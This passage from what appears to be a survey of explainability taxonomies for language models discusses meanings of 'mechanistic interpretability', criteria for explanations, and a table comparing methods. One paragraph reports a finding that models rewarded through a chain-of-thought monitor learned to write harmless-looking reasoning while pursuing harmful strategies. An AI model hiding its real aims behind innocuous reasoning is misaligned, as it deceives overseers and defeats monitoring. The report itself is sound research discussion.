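*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) takes four axes from the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025): scope, timing, applicable models and opacity at scale. Opacity at scale affects all large models, so it can't distinguish one method from another. The paper adds three dimensions: whether users understand the explanation, whether it helps them in practice, and whether it traces the model's real reasoning. In its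 medical example, a patient needs plain language, while a doctor also needs to know which changes in the evidence would change the diagnosis.

Gao and colleagues keep the split between intrinsic and post-hoc methods, and class probes and sparse autoencoders as post-hoc because they only approximate the model's own computation. They sort intrinsic designs by what makes them readable. For example, some networks must pass their predictions through concepts that people have named, while others activate only a few specialised modules for each input. They acknowledge that a design can follow several of their five principles, and they classify it by the mechanism that contributes most directly to its readability.

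*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the kind of language model they suit. Encoder-only models analyse a whole text at once, decoder-only models write one token after another, and encoder-decoder models do both. This sorting refines the old value "model-specific" and is useful to an engineer who has already chosen a model. It gives less information about the explanation, since probing works on all three kinds.

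### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The label that these surveys share is also the least consistent. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- In the narrow technical sense, it means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, it means any study of a model's internals.
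- In the narrow cultural sense, it means work by a particular community, which grew up largely around concerns about AI safety.
- In the broad cultural sense, it means all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, when most interpretability research concerned images. The community around the term then moved to language models, where other researchers had long been probing networks and studying single neurons. Many of those researchers later adopted the label too. As an example of the resulting confusion, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide by Neel Nanda. He classed activation patching, which swaps internal activity between runs, as mechanistic, but did not apply the label to the paper he credited with the technique.

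Probing counts as mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical sense of the term, but under the narrow technical sense only if someone also intervenes on what the probe has found. Under the narrow cultural sense, the answer depends on who did the probing, so two papers with identical methods could end up in different categories. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and that researchers now often classify it as mechanistic.

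Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this means that the explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. An explanation based on sparse autoencoder features could fail the ontic requirement, because some features may be artefacts of the autoencoder.

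Barez and colleagues' survey uses two criteria: a method must engage with the model's internals, and it must support causal claims through interventions. These work better as two yes-or-no attributes than as one label. A basic probe meets the first criterion but not the second. LIME doesn't meet the first, even though it changes the input and observes the result. Training-data attribution also fails the criteria, but the survey covers it because researchers increasingly combine it with the study of internals.

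### Language models as reinforcement learning agents

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. There has been little time for surveys of explainable reinforcement learning to cover this training. Puiutta and Veith, Krajna and colleagues, and Bekkemoen all chose their papers before ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and Saulières's selection ends in 2024.

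Saulières's three targets (action, sequence and policy) still transfer well to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, a sequence is a whole answer, and the policy is the model. An attribution graph for one token explains a single action. Barez and colleagues' survey reports that researchers still find it hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that extends over many tokens. Explaining sequences is therefore a weak area for language models, as it was among the works Saulières counted.

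A model produces its chain of thought the same way it produces its answer, so the chain of thought is part of its behaviour and rewards can shape it. When Baker and colleagues made a monitor's assessment of the written reasoning part of the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing harmful strategies. LIME's weights do not carry this risk under ordinary training. None of the shared attributes covers whether training rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, so a row for written reasoning should record this.

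### Extending the old scheme or starting again

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue for a new approach because intrinsic and post-hoc methods have both repeatedly produced explanations that later turned out to be unfaithful. They argue that intrinsically interpretable models often have parts that people can't interpret, and that post-hoc methods don't guarantee faithful explanations. They describe three alternatives: training a model so that an outside explanation method becomes faithful to it, designing a model so that an explanation's faithfulness is easy to measure, and having the model explain itself.

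The first two alternatives would fit the existing division into "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" if it also included Bekkemoen's group for systems modified before training. Only self-explanation would need a further change. Madsen and colleagues regard it as the most dangerous of the three because the explanation comes from a black box and they knew of no way to make it faithful.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues see a different reason for change, because they think explanations of language models that plan and act must suit developers, regulators, experts and the public. Dhaini and colleagues' interviews also suggest that different groups need different explanations. But patients differ in how well they understand an explanation, so understanding should be listed with the measured results, as fidelity is.

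The case for extension is that researchers often apply the same techniques to new objects, as Zhang and colleagues argue. A column for the object would keep LIME comparable with the newer methods. A few more columns deal with most of the other problems:

| Method | What it explains | Who or what produces it | Access needed | Tests causes by intervening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | one output | separate procedure | inputs and outputs | yes, on the input |
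| Probing | information in the activations | separate classifier | activations | no |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | one unit of internal activity | separate network | activations | only with a further experiment |
| Attribution graph | the steps towards one token | separate procedure | activations and weights | only with a further experiment |
| Training-data attribution | the origins of an output | separate procedure | training data, often gradients | no, unless someone retrains the model |
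| Chain of thought | one answer | the model itself | the written text | only with a further experiment |

Extending an existing framework seems the better choice, because a bank that has classified its older methods would not have to start over when it adopts a language model. The timing column could have a separate value for self-explanation, with a note on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Researchers would still have to test, for each model and kind of task, whether the answer depends on the explanation.
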